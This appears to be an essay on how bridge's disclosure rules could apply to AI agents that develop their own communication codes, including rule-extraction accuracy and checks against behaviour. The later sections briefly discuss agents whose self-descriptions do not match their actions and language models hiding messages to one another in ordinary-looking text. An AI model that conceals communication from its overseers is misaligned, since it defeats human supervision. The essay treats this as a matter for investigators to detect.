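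The ranges also don't show how common the extreme hands are. If the program regularly opened 1♥ with 4 points, its system would have been "highly unusual" under the WBF policy, and most world championship events would not have allowed it. If it did so only on a few odd hands, the range would make its system look more unusual than it was.

Averages don't show how much the hands behind a bid vary. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) compares a learned bidder's opening hands with its partner's estimates of them. Hands that opened 1♥ had 11.0 points on average, 4.7 of them in hearts, and the partner's estimates were the same, so the partner had learned what the bid meant on average. But an opponent told only "about 11 points" couldn't tell whether the bidder always had close to 11 or sometimes had 6 and sometimes 16.

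The partner's belief is a good starting point for an explanation, because bridge requires players to disclose what the partner knows. Designers would need to derive that belief from how the program actually plays. If the program searches before bidding, it may make calls that its network alone would not, and a description based only on the network would then be wrong about the program's bidding.

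### How accurate are short explanations?

Some bridge programs, such as GIB, start with hand-written rules that describe their bids. For a program without such rules, researchers can try to learn them from its decisions.

*Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model* (Ventos, Braun and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on a single decision. West opens 4♠, North doubles and East passes. South must either pass, leaving the opponents to play 4♠ doubled, or bid a new contract. Experts had not agreed on a precise rule for this choice.

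The researchers generated 1,000 hands for South and dealt the other cards 1,000 ways for each. They used double-dummy results to decide whether South should pass or bid, and dropped 39 hands where the answer was unclear. They then had programs learn readable rules from most of the remaining 961 hands, and tested the rules on the rest of those.

| Form of explanation | Average size | Average accuracy on new hands |
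|---|---|---|
| Decision tree using very specific features | 49 nodes | 83.7% |
| Decision tree using more general features | 22 nodes | 89.8% |
| Short set of rules | 6 rules | 83.5% |
| Longer set of rules | 20 rules | 88.2% |

Always predicting "pass" would have been right on about 65% of the hands, so even six rules captured much of the pattern, though they were wrong on about one hand in six. The longer set of rules was more accurate, but the largest tree was not, because it relied on details that didn't carry over to new hands.

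Bridge experts rewrote one of the trees as five rules. Two were simple: bid with no spades, and bid with at least six cards in another suit or at least 16 points. The other three depended on the exact lengths of the suits. Together, the rules were right on 90.6% of the hands. That figure includes hands the original tree had learned from, so it may overstate how well the rules would do on new ones.

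The test covered a choice between two actions in one auction, whereas a full bidding system has to cover an enormous number of auctions. Ventos and colleagues also tested the rules only on decisions calculated from double-dummy results, not on those of a self-taught bidder, whose habits might be harder to summarise. A program could explain each auction as it arises, as human players do when an opponent asks, but it would need enough time to sample hands and fit the rules.

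### Who is owed an explanation?

Bridge players explain their conventions to their opponents, since their partners already know the system. AI agents that work together would more often need to explain their conventions to a new partner, or to people who depend on or supervise their work. If two coding agents develop a shorthand for dividing up a program, the engineer who later fixes the program needs to understand that shorthand.

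Disclosure is harder to require between competitors. Bridge gives opponents a right to know a pair's conventions because the game is meant to test bidding and play, not secrecy. But companies whose agents negotiate with each other may have good reasons to keep some of their methods private. An auditor could check those methods without revealing them to the other company, although bridge has no equivalent.

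The exemption for general knowledge is also hard to apply to agents. A bridge player doesn't have to disclose what other players would know, but an agent trained on millions of games with its own copy may have no basis for judging what a person finds obvious. Almost everything such an agent knows about its partner comes from shared experience, so it would need to be disclosed by bridge's standard.

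The same is true of bluffs. A bluff may surprise a human partner as much as the opponents, but a copy trained on the same games will have learned how often it occurs. Two copies could hardly claim, then, that a regular bluff was one player's private decision. The language models given shared written principles avoided some of these problems because the principles prohibited arbitrary codes.

### Checking the explanation against behaviour

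An investigator with access to a bidding program can test it much more thoroughly than human players, by running it on as many deals as necessary. The experts in the 2015 case had only 112 leads. The investigator can then count two kinds of error: hands that fit the description of a call but lead the program to make a different one, and hands that don't fit but lead it to make that call anyway.

In the miniature game, "two to four hearts" produces only the first kind of error. "Exactly two hearts" would produce only the second, because it misses the hands with four. This difference matters to someone deciding how to respond, but a single accuracy figure could hide it. The deals should also resemble the ones the program will play, since a description can be accurate on common hands and badly wrong on rare ones where a mistake has serious consequences.

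An agent that can describe its own conventions in words still needs this check, because its description may be plausible but not match what it does. In bridge, the bidder's partner explains the bid, so an investigator could also ask the receiving agent what it understood and compare the answer with what the sender held.

An explanation can also go out of date. The WBF's 2023 policy normally allowed a pair to replace an agreement during a championship only from the second morning after other contestants received notice. An agent that keeps learning may change its conventions without anyone deciding to. Its designers would need to repeat the check after every update, or stop its learning while others rely on the explanation.

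These checks work only if the investigator looks at the right part of the agent's behaviour. A perfect record of Fantoni and Nunes's bids and cards would not have shown the angle at which they placed a card on the table. Software can prevent some signals of this kind, for example by sending a partner only the name of the card at a fixed time. It can't prevent an agent from sending a message through its choice of card, which is how encrypted signals work.

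### What openness costs

Disclosure in bridge lets opponents plan a defence to an artificial bid and learn more about the hidden cards before play begins. Explanations also take work to prepare and time to read. The WBF normally limited pairs to six extra sheets with their convention card, so a pair couldn't satisfy the disclosure rule by handing its opponents hundreds of pages.

In Hanabi, explaining a code doesn't lower the score, because there are no opponents. Even the hat code, in which four players learn what to do from one hint, takes only a few paragraphs to describe. The team loses points only if its designers replace an efficient code with one that people can also use at the table.

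Disclosure may slow agents down even when they have no opponents. If agents under time pressure have to describe every message before acting on it, they could lose the time that a short code was meant to save. They could instead publish the code beforehand and keep a record for later checks, as long as nobody needs to step in before the work is finished.

### Unfamiliar codes and concealed ones

A code that outsiders can't understand isn't necessarily meant to deceive them. Yeh and Lin's program opened 1♥ to show spades because that helped the pair reach good contracts. Its opponents always passed, so confusing them would have gained nothing. Disclosing the meaning lets people understand the bid, and the program's copies can still use it as well as before.

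A secret code loses much of its value when outsiders can read it. If opponents knew what a vertical card meant, they could use the information too, and they could report the pair for breaking the rules. Investigators can therefore ask how much worse a pair would do if everyone understood its code. A legal bidding system can also gain points from opponents who don't know it, so investigators would need to allow for the loss that disclosure normally causes.

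A declarer needs the key as well as the rule to read encrypted signals, so publishing the rule isn't enough. An investigator should therefore test whether someone with the full explanation can read the actual messages. Language models could likewise hide messages to one another in text that looks ordinary to a reader.

Concealment can cause harm even if nobody intends it. If training rewards a pair of agents for beating opponents who can learn to read their signals, the agents may develop signals that are harder to read because those score better. Bridge's disclosure rules partly address this by covering agreements that partners have never discussed. A designer who didn't program a signaling code could still have a duty to look for it and explain it.
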